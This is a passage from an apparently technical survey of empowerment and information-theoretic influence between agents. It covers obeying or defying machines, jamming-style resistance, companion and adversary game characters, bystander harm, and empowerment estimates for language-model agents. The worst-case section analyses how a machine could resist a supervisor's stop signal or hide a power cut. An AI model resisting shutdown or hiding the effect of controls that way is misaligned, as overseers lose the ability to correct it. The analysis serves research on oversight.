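| Defies with probability 0.8, otherwise random | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| Always defies | 0 | 1 |

At q = 0.8, the probabilities are the same as for a fully obedient machine on the noisy line, so the capacity alone cannot show whether the line or the machine limits A's influence. Capacity also falls faster than obedience. If the machine obeys half of the time and otherwise responds at random, A has less than a fifth of the maximum capacity.

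A machine B that always does the opposite of what A says gives A as much capacity as one that always obeys, because B's behaviour varies just as much with A's messages. If A knows this, it can halt B by sending "continue". If A doesn't know, it will get the wrong result every time, but A's capacity will still be 1 bit.

Consistent defiance is easy to discover. Suppose B is equally likely to be obedient or defiant and stays that way for ten steps, and neither A nor the observer knows which it is at the start. The capacity over the ten steps is 9 bits, since the uncertainty about B reduces it by only 1 bit. But if B tosses a secret coin at every step to decide whether to obey or defy, the capacity is 0.

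### A target that learns

Holding B's policy fixed makes sense for a simple machine, but people and many artificial agents change how they respond as they gain experience. A's messages can be part of that experience.

Suppose the machine obeys A over a perfect line until it has halted twice, then keeps running no matter what A sends. A's capacity in the first step is 1 bit. If the machine always obeyed, the capacity over ten steps would be 10 bits. But this machine can halt at most twice, so only 56 sequences of states are possible. The capacity over ten steps is therefore log₂ 56 ≈ 5.81 bits.

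When B's state includes its memory, the fixed part of the channel is B's learning rule instead of its policy. A's best policy also changes. If the machine always obeyed, A could achieve capacity by tossing a coin for each message, but here that would use up A's influence after four steps on average.

Learning can also make B more responsive. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) trained B to increase A's potential influence over it. They did this because agents that train together often learn to expect certain behaviour from a partner instead of reacting to what it does, and can then fail when the partner changes its policy.

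The method adds A's transfer empowerment over B's next action to the agents' task reward as a bonus. One neural network proposes varied actions for A, and another predicts those actions from B's response. More accurate predictions increase the bonus, so training pushes B to respond differently to different actions. The proposed actions are used only to calculate the bonus.

Van der Heiden and colleagues compared this with the bonus that Jaques and colleagues used, which rewards the actual mutual information between agents' actions. Actual mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, so rewarding it favours varied behaviour even when the task has one best action. Potential influence can be high even when both agents act predictably, as long as B would react if A acted differently.

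In one task, a speaker that could not move had to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. The easier version had three landmarks and three symbols. The harder one had six landmarks but only five symbols, so the speaker could not give each landmark its own symbol. It also had six obstacles that only the speaker could see. In a navigation task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The baseline was MADDPG, a method that uses every agent's observations during training but not afterwards.

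| Result (% of episodes) | Baseline | Bonus for actual influence | Bonus for potential influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener reached target, easier version | 92.0 | 88.0 | 91.1 |
| Listener reached target, harder version | 40.5 | 31.5 | 61.1 |
| Navigation succeeded | 80.5 | 61.9 | 89.9 |

The bonus for potential influence helped most where the listener depended most on the speaker. But the paper reports no spread across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of each difference is chance. In the navigation task, a bonus for the capacity from all the agents' actions to the overall state did even better, with a 95.9% success rate. That bonus does not isolate one agent's influence over another, so something more general may explain part of the gain.

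Two years later, the same group reported more mixed results from three speaker–listener tasks in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022). In the simplest task, listeners trained with the potential-influence bonus ended almost twice as far from the target as the baseline listeners (0.414 against 0.221). In the second, both ended about the same distance away. In the hardest, the bonus reduced the distance from 0.520 to 0.440 and the rate of hitting obstacles from 60.3% to 26.6%. The bonus for actual influence gave the largest distances in all three tasks, but this comparison was confounded because only the potential-influence bonus was built on the baseline's centralized training method.

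In the hardest task, the baseline listener never chose to wait. The listener trained with a bonus for potential influence learned to wait when the speaker sent a particular symbol, which in effect became a "stop" signal. Van der Heiden and colleagues suggest that the bonus kept this rarely useful action available.

The bonus does not depend on whether B's reaction is a good one. A listener that always moved in the opposite direction to the speaker's instructions would earn the same bonus as one that followed them. Only the task reward favours following the instructions.

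### A target that resists

A more cautious analyst can ask how much influence A would keep if B did everything it could to remove it. This worst-case capacity is

max over p(a) of [min over B's policies of I(A; B′)].

If B alone decides whether it runs or halts, the answer is 0, because B can keep running whatever A sends. When the output is B's actions rather than its states, the worst case is always 0 for the same reason. A threat that works only through what B expects also scores 0.

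The influence that remains bypasses B's decisions. In one of Capdepuy's examples, two agents stand beside a well, and an agent that enters it cannot get out without the other's help. Once B is in the well, A can leave it there or get it out, and B cannot change the outcome. A's capacity over B's location is then 1 bit even in the worst case.

Cutting the machine's power also bypasses its decisions, but here the capacity depends on how the analyst describes B's state. If the only states are running and halted, B can resist by halting permanently, so an observer cannot tell whether A has cut the power, and the capacity is 0. If the analyst counts "without power" as a third state, B cannot imitate it, and the capacity is 1 bit. The minimization leaves out what B loses by resisting, so it allows for a machine that halts permanently just to hide the effect of the switch.

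Information theory's arbitrarily varying channel can model agent A's influence over an agent B that resists. *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) defines this channel by the probability W(y|x,s) of an output y given the sender's input x and a channel state s that a jammer controls. In this case, x is A's action, s is B's decision and y is B's resulting state.

Suppose that at each step A can send B one unit of fuel or none, and B can add one unit from its own tank or none. B burns all of this fuel, and an observer sees whether it burns zero, one or two units. If B tosses a coin to decide whether to add fuel, the capacity is 0.5 bits, because the observer can tell what A did when B burns zero or two units but not when it burns one. If B sees A's delivery first, it can choose to add a unit only when A sends none. B then always burns one unit, so the capacity is 0.

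B can also hide A's choices without seeing them if it knows A's code, the list of delivery sequences that stand for A's possible messages. B picks a sequence from the list at random and follows it when adding fuel. The observer sees only the sum of the two sequences and cannot tell which is A's. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) calls the jammer's sequence an "impostor".

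A channel that allows this trick is called symmetrizable. Formally, the jammer must have a strategy U(s|x̂), which gives the probability of choosing s when imitating the input x̂, such that

Σ W(y|x,s) U(s|x̂) = Σ W(y|x̂,s) U(s|x), summed over s,

for all inputs x and x̂ and every output y. Swapping the real input with the imitated one then leaves the output's probabilities unchanged. A theorem restated in *Robust Joint Message and State Transmission under Arbitrarily Varying Jamming* (2025) says that, with a fixed code, the capacity is above 0 if and only if the channel is not symmetrizable.

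In the fuel example, B satisfies the condition by adding the amount it imitates, so the capacity with a fixed code is 0. If A and the observer share a randomly chosen code that B does not know, and B cannot see the deliveries, the capacity returns to 0.5 bits.

Agents usually observe a message before they respond to it. *Rateless codes for AVC models* (2007) calls interference from such an agent "nosy noise" and allows the jammer to see the whole sequence of inputs in advance. It finds that, with randomly chosen codes, capacity depends only on whether the jammer sees the current input. This is why the capacity is either 0.5 bits or 0, depending on whether B sees each delivery.

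Seeing the message also gives B more ways to resist. *Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels with Non-Causal Side Information at the Jammer* (2020) considers a channel that either copies or reverses its input. A jammer that cannot see the input has to reverse both possible inputs at the same rate, while one that can see it may choose a separate rate for each. The machine can still reduce the capacity to 0 without seeing A's message, by reversing half of all messages at random, but if it can see the message, it can simply keep running.

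In practice, resistance often uses resources or brings penalties. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* limits the resources a jammer can use on average, which rules out the impostor if imitation would exceed that limit. Suppose an inspector would replace the machine if it disobeyed more than 10% of A's messages. B can then do no worse than reverse each message with probability 0.1. With a shared random code, A keeps 0.531 bits, the same as on the noisy line. The worst case over all policies is therefore mainly useful for finding influence that needs no cooperation from B. For a target with its own reasons to comply, a limit on resistance gives a more realistic figure.

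### Two supervisors and one machine

A second agent can change A's capacity even if B's way of responding stays the same. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, studied this with a multiple-access channel, in which two or more senders share one output. One of their examples corresponds to a machine that obeys two supervisors when they agree and runs or halts at random when they disagree. A's capacity then depends on the other supervisor's policy:

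| What the second supervisor does | A's capacity over the machine (bits) |
|---|---|
| Copies A's message | 1 |
| Always sends "continue" | 0.322 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.189 |
| Always sends the opposite message | 0 |

Capdepuy and colleagues also calculated how much the two senders can convey together. In this example, the total is 0.5 bits if they choose their messages independently and 1 bit if they coordinate. In a search of about 1.5 million small channels, coordination at most doubled the total, but they did not prove that this always holds.

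The extra information comes from whatever coordinates the supervisors, not from either one's own choices. If both follow the same random timetable, the machine follows it too, but that influence should be credited to whoever wrote the timetable. Capdepuy and colleagues show that once an observer knows the timetable, coordination cannot raise the total above what independent senders could achieve.

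A shared timetable can still help the supervisors divide their influence. In the earlier example, a machine runs only if exactly one of two supervisors presses a button. Neither supervisor has any capacity over the machine while the other presses at random with probability 1/2. But if they take turns and the idle one never presses, each can convey 1 bit in each of its own steps, or an average of 0.5 bits per step over all steps.

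Physical contact makes it harder to separate the agents' effects. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents in a row of tiles, where each could stay put or move one tile left or right. They moved at the same time and could not share a tile. With two empty tiles between them, the agents had a total capacity of 2 log₂ 3 = 3.17 bits. With one tile between them, the total fell to 2.92 bits, or 3 with coordination. When they stood side by side, the total was 2.5 bits, or 2.58 with coordination.

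When the agents had to move and could not stay put, the total was 2 bits at every distance. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore call these cases "non-interfering", even though the agents can block each other. The term concerns what both agents together convey about the whole row, and A may still have influence over B's position. Suppose A stands just to the left of B:

- If B tries to move left, it succeeds only if A also moves left and makes room. A's capacity over B's position is 1 bit.
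- If B moves right, it succeeds whatever A does, and the capacity is 0.
- If B tosses a coin to choose a direction, the capacity is 0.5 bits.

A's ability to block B is the same in all three cases. It affects B's position only when B wants to go where A is standing.

### When every agent maximizes

The second supervisor's policy may change while A looks for its own best policy. If every agent tries to increase its capacity, each one's choice changes the problem the others face. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

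Capdepuy calculated such equilibria for two agents that control a shared state with two values. In one version, A has most of the control over the state's next value when the state has the first value, and B has most of it when the state has the second. In the first case, A's capacity is 0.278 bits if B takes one of its two actions and 0.119 bits if B takes the other. At equilibrium, B takes the action that leaves A with less capacity, because that action makes a switch to the second value more likely. A does the same to B when the state has the second value. Each agent ends up with about 0.06 bits on average, although other policies would have given each about 0.15.

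In another version, the same state gives both agents more control. The best of four equilibria gave each agent 0.50 bits, the highest value possible, and the worst gave each 0.16. Agents that maximize their own control therefore don't always end up with little of it, but they can settle on a poor equilibrium even when they have a common interest.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* extends the idea to continuous movements. It models the agents as an interference channel, in which every sender has its own receiver. Each agent's actions send a signal to its own future state, and the other agents' actions add noise.

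To make the calculation manageable, the method approximates the effects of small actions as linear and puts them into a matrix F. The block F(n,m) measures how sensitive agent n's future state is to agent m's actions. Diagonal blocks, such as F(1,1), describe agents' effects on themselves, and off-diagonal blocks, such as F(2,1), describe their effects on others.

Each agent divides its limited effort by water-filling, which puts more effort where there is less noise. Suppose an agent has three units of effort and two equally responsive directions, with noise levels of 1 and 2. It puts two units in the first direction and one in the second, so that effort plus noise equals 3 in both. If another agent's actions then raise the noise in the first direction from 1 to 3, the best division becomes one unit in the first and two in the second, for a total of 4 in each. The agent's capacity falls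 from 1.085 to 0.708 bits.

This new division changes the noise that the other agent faces, so the other agent has to recalculate its own division. Iterative water-filling repeats these updates for each agent in turn until the divisions stop changing and the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions, the process reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

The result is a measure of each agent's control over itself. The off-diagonal blocks enter only as sources of noise, but they also contain what is needed to calculate influence over others. Suppose two agents can each push in only one direction, and each push has three times the average squared size of the background noise. The formula ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise) then gives both kinds of influence:

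| Strength of a push's effect on the other agent, relative to its effect on oneself | Capacity over own state (bits) | Capacity over the other agent's state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Half | 0.720 | 0.124 |
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.404 |

A stronger connection raises each agent's influence over the other and lowers its control over itself. The figures in the right-hand column assume that the other agent also pushes at random, as in the equilibrium calculation. If B stayed still, A's capacity over B's state would be 0.404 bits for the half-strength connection and 1 bit for the equal one. To measure A's influence over B under B's present policy, an analyst therefore has to replace B's hypothetical pushes with its real behaviour.

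The paper's first test used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its capacity measured how much it could control its own angle 1.3 seconds ahead. When each agent chose actions to increase its own capacity and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there while the tendon held the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both reach the upright position, but each then generally had less capacity than a dominant agent.

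In a second version, the right-hand agent tried to increase the left-hand agent's capacity instead of its own. The left-hand agent could then swing upright at some strengths that had been too low before, and this range was wider when the right-hand agent was stronger.

In both versions, one agent affected what the other could do, but neither was trying to maximize its influence. The dominant pendulum held its partner back as a side effect of pursuing its own control. The helper maximized how much its partner could control itself, not how much the helper could control its partner. The paper says that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but leaves this for future work.

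It does report the size of the off-diagonal blocks in a simulated flock of 125 agents, where each agent tended to align its direction with its neighbours'. The average size was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the closest pairs and 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant. Within the time covered by the calculation, an agent's actions therefore had almost no direct effect on distant members of the flock. These values measure sensitivity, and converting them into capacities in bits would also require knowing the noise in each agent's state and the limit on its effort.

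## How influence over others relates to empowerment

In the second pendulum experiment, the right-hand agent gave its partner more control over the partner's own movements. That is different from gaining influence over the partner, and also from gaining control over itself. With two agents, A and B, there are three separate quantities:

- A's own empowerment is the capacity of the channel from A's actions to A's own later states.
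- A's transfer empowerment over B is the capacity of the channel from A's actions to B's later states.
- A's effect on B's empowerment is the amount by which A can raise or lower the capacity of the channel from B's actions to B's own later states.

### A room with eight doors

Suppose B is about to leave a room by one of eight doors, each leading to a different place. B can bring about eight outcomes, so B's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A sits outside with a switch that locks or unlocks all the doors at once, and a lamp that shows whether they are locked.

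A has only two actions, so no channel that starts at A's switch can carry more than 1 bit. A's own empowerment is 1 bit, because A can turn the lamp on or off. A's transfer empowerment over B's location is also 1 bit, because anyone who sees whether B got out can tell what A did. But if A locks the doors, B's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 0.

A can remove 3 bits with a one-bit switch because the 3 bits are not information that A sends. They are the difference between two capacities, and A's choice decides which of the two B has. If r(a) is the situation that follows A's action a, and E_B(r) is B's empowerment in situation r, the most that A can change is

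max over a of E_B(r(a)) − min over a of E_B(r(a)).

With 1,024 doors on the same switch, A would still have 1 bit of transfer empowerment but could remove 10 bits from B.

The two quantities can come apart in either direction:

| What A can do, and what B does | A's transfer empowerment over B's location (bits) | Most that A can take from B's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock all the doors; B always tries to leave | 1 | 3 |
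| Lock all the doors; B stays half of the time | 0.322 | 3.17 |
| Lock all the doors; B always stays | 0 | 3.17 |
| Change where each door leads; B always uses the same door | 3 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, staying counts as a ninth option, so B's empowerment with the doors unlocked is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If B always stays, A's switch doesn't affect where B is, so A's transfer empowerment is 0, even though A can still take away all of B's other options. The figures differ because transfer empowerment holds B's policy fixed, whereas B's empowerment is a maximum over everything B could do. In the bottom row, A decides where B ends up, but B could still reach any of the eight places by choosing a different door.

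A's effect on B's empowerment can also be potential or realized. If A never touches the switch, B keeps all 3 bits, although A could remove them at any time.

### Companions and adversaries

Salge and Polani brought these quantities together in a proposal for robots that work near people. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself, and looked for a quantity that a robot could calculate for each law. To preserve itself, the robot keeps its own empowerment high, since a broken robot has none. To protect a person, it keeps the person's empowerment high. In place of obedience, it keeps the person's transfer empowerment over the robot high by staying where the person can affect it and responding consistently.

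They illustrated the idea with simulations. In one, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, though only if the person is close enough to walk past it. In another, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a set distance. The person's transfer empowerment over the robot is higher in a ring at that distance, where one step can stop the robot. The robot's own empowerment begins to drop in the same ring. In a third, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, so the person can influence it from across the room.

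Salge and Polani conclude from the ring that control over a shared variable is a limited resource. With eight doors, B's location has nine possible values, counting the room itself, so its entropy cannot exceed 3.17 bits. Suppose B picks a door at random and A locks the doors with probability 1/9 at each step. A then contributes 0.50 bits to B's location and B contributes 2.67, which together reach the limit. If A locks them with probability 1/2, A contributes 1 bit and B only 1.5.

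This is one reason Salge and Polani want a robot to maximize the person's influence over the robot and not the reverse. Maximizing the robot's influence over the person could reward it for taking control away from them. The other reason is that some influence passes through the target's own responses. A robot can adjust its responses so that a person can direct it more easily, but people should not have to adjust theirs to suit a robot.

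A year earlier, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had used the reverse direction for a companion in a computer game. (An NPC, or non-player character, is one that the program controls.) The player, the companion and their enemies take turns to move, shoot or wait. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

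0.2 × its own empowerment + 0.3 × its transfer empowerment over the player + 0.5 × the player's empowerment.

When an enemy aimed at the player, the companion shot the enemy, even if the companion was in no danger. A dead player has no empowerment, so any positive weight on the player's empowerment produced this behaviour. When the player left through a narrow corridor, the companion's own empowerment was higher if it stayed in the middle of the room, where it had more ways to move, but a weight of at least 0.3 on the transfer term made it follow. The companion also preferred squares diagonal to the player, where it did not block the player's way.

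In the hardest scenario, enemies threatened both the player and the companion. The companion first saved itself and let the player take a hit, then shot the player's attacker. If the hit would have killed the player, the companion sacrificed itself instead.

The basic formula also produced two unwanted behaviours. The companion looked only two steps ahead, so it ignored wounds that would not kill the player within that time. Guckelsberger and colleagues made characters' actions fail more often as their health declined, so that every wound reduced empowerment. The companion also tended to avoid the player's line of fire, because the formula treated all player actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers fixed this by having the companion disregard player actions that would probably leave it with no empowerment.

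In the 2018 game with a hostile character, Guckelsberger and colleagues kept the formula but gave the player's empowerment a negative weight:

| Quantity | Companion's weight | Adversary's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Its own empowerment | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Its transfer empowerment over the player | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The player's empowerment | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Transfer empowerment has a positive weight in both columns. It keeps the character in a position to affect the player, which is as useful for harming the player as for helping them.

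On a platform surrounded by lava, the adversary pushed the player off and blocked the way back. When it could also heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive. The player was too weak to return to the platform and so had little empowerment, while controlling a living player increased the adversary's own empowerment. When its own empowerment was given less weight, the adversary let the player die. On another level, the adversary could step on triggers that fired distant turrets. Its transfer empowerment was highest around the triggers for whichever turret was aimed at the player, and it used them to attack from another part of the level.

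These results show that the three quantities can produce recognizably helpful and hostile behavior without any description of the player's goals. The researchers designed small levels for these studies and chose the weights by experiment. Neither study measured how human players experienced the characters.

### A bystander whom the objective leaves out

The companion's formula covers both the player and the companion. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a person whom an assistant's objective leaves out. Their grid worlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. One kind of assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach goals that it inferred from the user's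 behaviour.

Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if their total empowerment over a run is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's inferred goals |
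|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assisting one person's empowerment therefore reduced the bystander's in 27–56% of layouts. The difference between the two objectives is statistically clear only in the last two rows.

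The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. An assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another, which could also pull boxes, built a narrow passage and stood in it. A third, which could move any box, left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user. The assistants with a freezing action used it when the bystander tried to move near the user.

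Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goals treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant pursuing the user's empowerment gains less from freezing, because the calculation of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. Both assistants in the bottom row had the same actions available, but their policies led to very different results for the bystander. Knowing what an assistant could do to someone is therefore not enough to predict how much empowerment that person will lose.

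The percentages depend heavily on the choice of comparison. An assistant that acts randomly will sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that never does so counts as disempowering. It would not count as disempowering if it were compared with an assistant that did nothing. The layouts are also unusual, because the program that generates them starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off. Finally, the definition counts any loss, however small, so a high percentage does not mean that bystanders lost a lot.

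Including the bystander in the assistant's objective helped the bystander in some layouts, but users reached their goals less often. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. In those 106, an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest.

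### Plasticity, the target's side of the channel

A's influence over B depends on how B responds. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* turns this dependence into a measure of its own. An agent's plasticity is the most directed information that can pass from what it observes to what it does, over a chosen set of environments:

plasticity of B = max over environments of I(B's observations → B's actions).

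If B's only environment is A, then B observes A's actions, and the maximum over environments is a maximum over A's policies. In this case, B's plasticity equals A's potential influence over B's actions. For example, the machine that obeys with probability 0.8 and otherwise acts at random has a plasticity of 0.531 bits per step.

The paper's first main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. The paper treats both agent and environment as rules that turn a history of signals into the next signal, so swapping the two turns the definition of plasticity into that of empowerment. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker and observe each other's actions, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose between, and the more Bob's play can depend on hers.

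The choice of environments determines whether plasticity describes realized or potential influence. The machine's plasticity is 0.531 bits relative to all possible supervisors, but 0 relative to the contented supervisor alone, because the machine's observations then never vary.

The second main result is a limit on how much two agents can influence each other at the same time. For a fixed pair of policies and the same time windows, A's influence on B and B's influence on A cannot add up to more than either side's signals can carry. If each agent sends one of two signals at each of ten steps, the limit is 10 bits. The paper's example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely.

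This limit applies to realized influence but not to potential influence. Suppose A always repeats B's last signal, B always repeats A's, and A goes first. By varying its signals over ten steps, A could pass 10 bits to B. B could pass only 9 bits to A, because A's first signal comes before any of B's, so their potential influence totals 19 bits. Under their present policies, however, every signal copies the first, so at most 1 bit passes between them. Two agents that respond fully to each other can therefore have much more potential influence than realized influence.

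### Potential and effective empowerment

Many recent papers use "empowerment" for the information that passes under an agent's current policy. This is a lower bound on the capacity, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it "on-policy empowerment". Training can only teach the agent to use more of the capacity in a given state or to move to a state that has more, because it cannot raise the capacity of the state itself.

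Researchers often settle for the lower bound because the capacity is hard to calculate in large environments. One shortcut trains a neural network to guess which action an agent took from the states before and after it. If q(a|s,s′) is the probability that the network gives to the actual action, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to it, then on average

log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s) ≤ on-policy empowerment ≤ empowerment.

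The estimate can be too low because the network predicts poorly or because the agent does not use its options. For the contented supervisor, the policy and a well-trained network both give "continue" a probability of 1. The estimate is therefore log 1 − log 1 = 0, however well the "stop" signal works.

Ji and colleagues define both quantities in terms of skills. A skill is a complete rule for reacting to states, such as "go to the third door and through it". Let Z be the skill that the agent picks and S₊ the state after a random number of steps. From a starting state s₀,

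- effective empowerment is I(Z; S₊ | s₀) for the skills that the agent has, each equally likely;
- potential empowerment is the maximum of I(Z; S₊ | s₀) over all the skills it could have and how often it uses them.

They point out that the usual methods for teaching agents varied skills maximize only effective empowerment, and they know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment in large, continuous environments. Because their definition of effective empowerment gives every skill equal weight, it describes what an agent has learned to do more than what it usually does. An agent that had learned to use all eight doors would have an effective empowerment of 3 bits even if it always left by the first door.

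Their main theorem describes potential empowerment as a radius. Each skill leads to some probability distribution over later states. As in Gao and colleagues' formula for capacity, potential empowerment is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence of any reachable distribution from a central one, q, with q chosen to make that largest divergence as small as possible. For the eight doors, if S₊ is the place where B ends up, q gives each place a probability of 1/8, and each door leads to a distribution log₂ 8 = 3 bits from q. A state with high potential empowerment is central in that very different futures can be reached from it. In one test, an agent needed a key to enter parts of a grid. When it sought potential empowerment, it picked up the key before moving to the middle.

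A second result expresses the same quantity as time saved. Someone who picks one of the eight doors at random on each attempt needs eight attempts on average to reach a particular place, while someone who commits to the right door needs one. The difference in logarithms, log₂ 8 − log₂ 1, is again 3 bits. Narrow openings between two areas often have high potential empowerment because committing to a direction there saves a lot of time.

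Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment helps with tasks that the agent does not yet know. If the reward in each state is independent and random, an agent that picks its best skill for those rewards is guaranteed a minimum average return that grows with its empowerment. This holds only when there are finitely many states and none is expected in advance to matter more than another. For example, an agent that can set a dial to a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre has almost 20 bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes smoothly with the dial's position, all the settings are worth nearly the same. Even with a few states, two reliable options can give more empowerment than three unreliable ones but worse average results.

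Studies that report "effective" empowerment do not always calculate it. Yang and colleagues state that they mean effective empowerment throughout, and their definition uses the agents' current policies. But their estimate gives equal weight to each first action the bystander could take, then has everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step window. The percentages in their table therefore describe the options that remained open to the bystander in the situations the assistant created, whether or not the bystander would have used them.

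### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates effective empowerment from records of what language model agents do. Its method, EELMA, converts the text of each state and action into a list of numbers, then trains two scoring functions to recognize which later state came from the same run. One function uses only the present state, and the other also uses the agent's action. The average difference between their scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds to the prediction.

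They first tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. Both are simple enough that effective empowerment can be calculated directly by counting how often each action led to each state, and EELMA's estimates closely agreed with the results. When the researchers varied the wording of the state descriptions, counting became unreliable because it treated each wording as a different state. On the grid, counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

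Agents with higher estimates also tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and performance fell too.

Song and colleagues then applied the method to WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, with three OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3. Estimated empowerment correlated with task reward at between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. With only three models, these correlations rest on few data points. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* adds environments in which agents use tools, and finds that empowerment also predicts performance in customer service.

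EELMA can also pick out important moments within a run. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The empowerment estimate averaged 0.365 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.127 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of the estimation error. EELMA produced these estimates without any information that logging in mattered, which makes the result promising for monitoring agents that gain access they should not have.

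EELMA measures an agent's influence over the states of its own environment, which is different from transfer empowerment. Song and colleagues note that EELMA does not measure influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions or actions.

The score also depends on what the agent was trying to do while the researchers recorded it. They gave their agents many different goals, which made the agents' actions vary. An equally capable agent that pursued the same goal in every run would act more predictably and could score lower.

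In the grid and the puzzle, Song and colleagues knew the rules, so they could calculate the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agents' effective empowerment fell further below this capacity as they added boxes or disks. Rewards also fell, which suggests that the agents were struggling with the harder versions, but an agent that could use all of its options and chose not to would show the same gap. On the websites, EELMA estimates only effective empowerment, with no capacity to compare it with. An agent that found the password but never typed it would not produce the jump in the estimate, even though it could log in.

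## Unexercised power in social theory and game theory

Long before anyone calculated empowerment, political scientists and philosophers argued over whether a person who could control others, but doesn't, has power over them. Some define power by what happens when a person exercises it, while others treat it as a capacity that someone can have without ever using.

### Power as a change in what B does

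The best-known definition of power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957). For Dahl, A's power over B is the degree to which A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. By this definition, someone who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they would have done so anyway. A police officer who sends cars left or right at a junction where most would go straight ahead does have power over the drivers.

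Dahl measures A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B responds in that way if A does nothing. In his main example, a professor wants a student, Jones, to read a book over the holidays. The chance that Jones reads it is one in a hundred if the professor does nothing. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so the professor has no power over Jones's reading by that means. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

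The two probabilities are also the two rows of a channel's table, so each of Dahl's examples has a capacity:

| Example | p₁ | p₂ | M | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor threatens to fail Jones | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.919 |
| A president appeals on television for a tax increase, and the Senate votes for it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.092 |
| A bystander commands drivers to keep right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
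| A parent asks a son to stay at home, which makes him go swimming | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Dahl's M does not depend on how often A acts, although critics often describe his theory as one of exercised power. A professor who never threatens anyone has the same M as one who threatens every student. In this respect M is closer to capacity than to transfer entropy, and for a two-row table M and capacity are 0 in exactly the same cases. Unlike capacity, M depends on the direction of the influence. The parent has a full bit of capacity over the disobedient son, as A has over the machine that always does the opposite of what A says, but Dahl calls the parent's influence "negative power".

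Dahl's theory also emphasizes the exercise of power in its treatment of resources. Dahl calls the resources that A can draw on, such as a president's right to appoint judges, the base of A's power. The base is "inert" until A uses it through some means, such as a promise or a threat.

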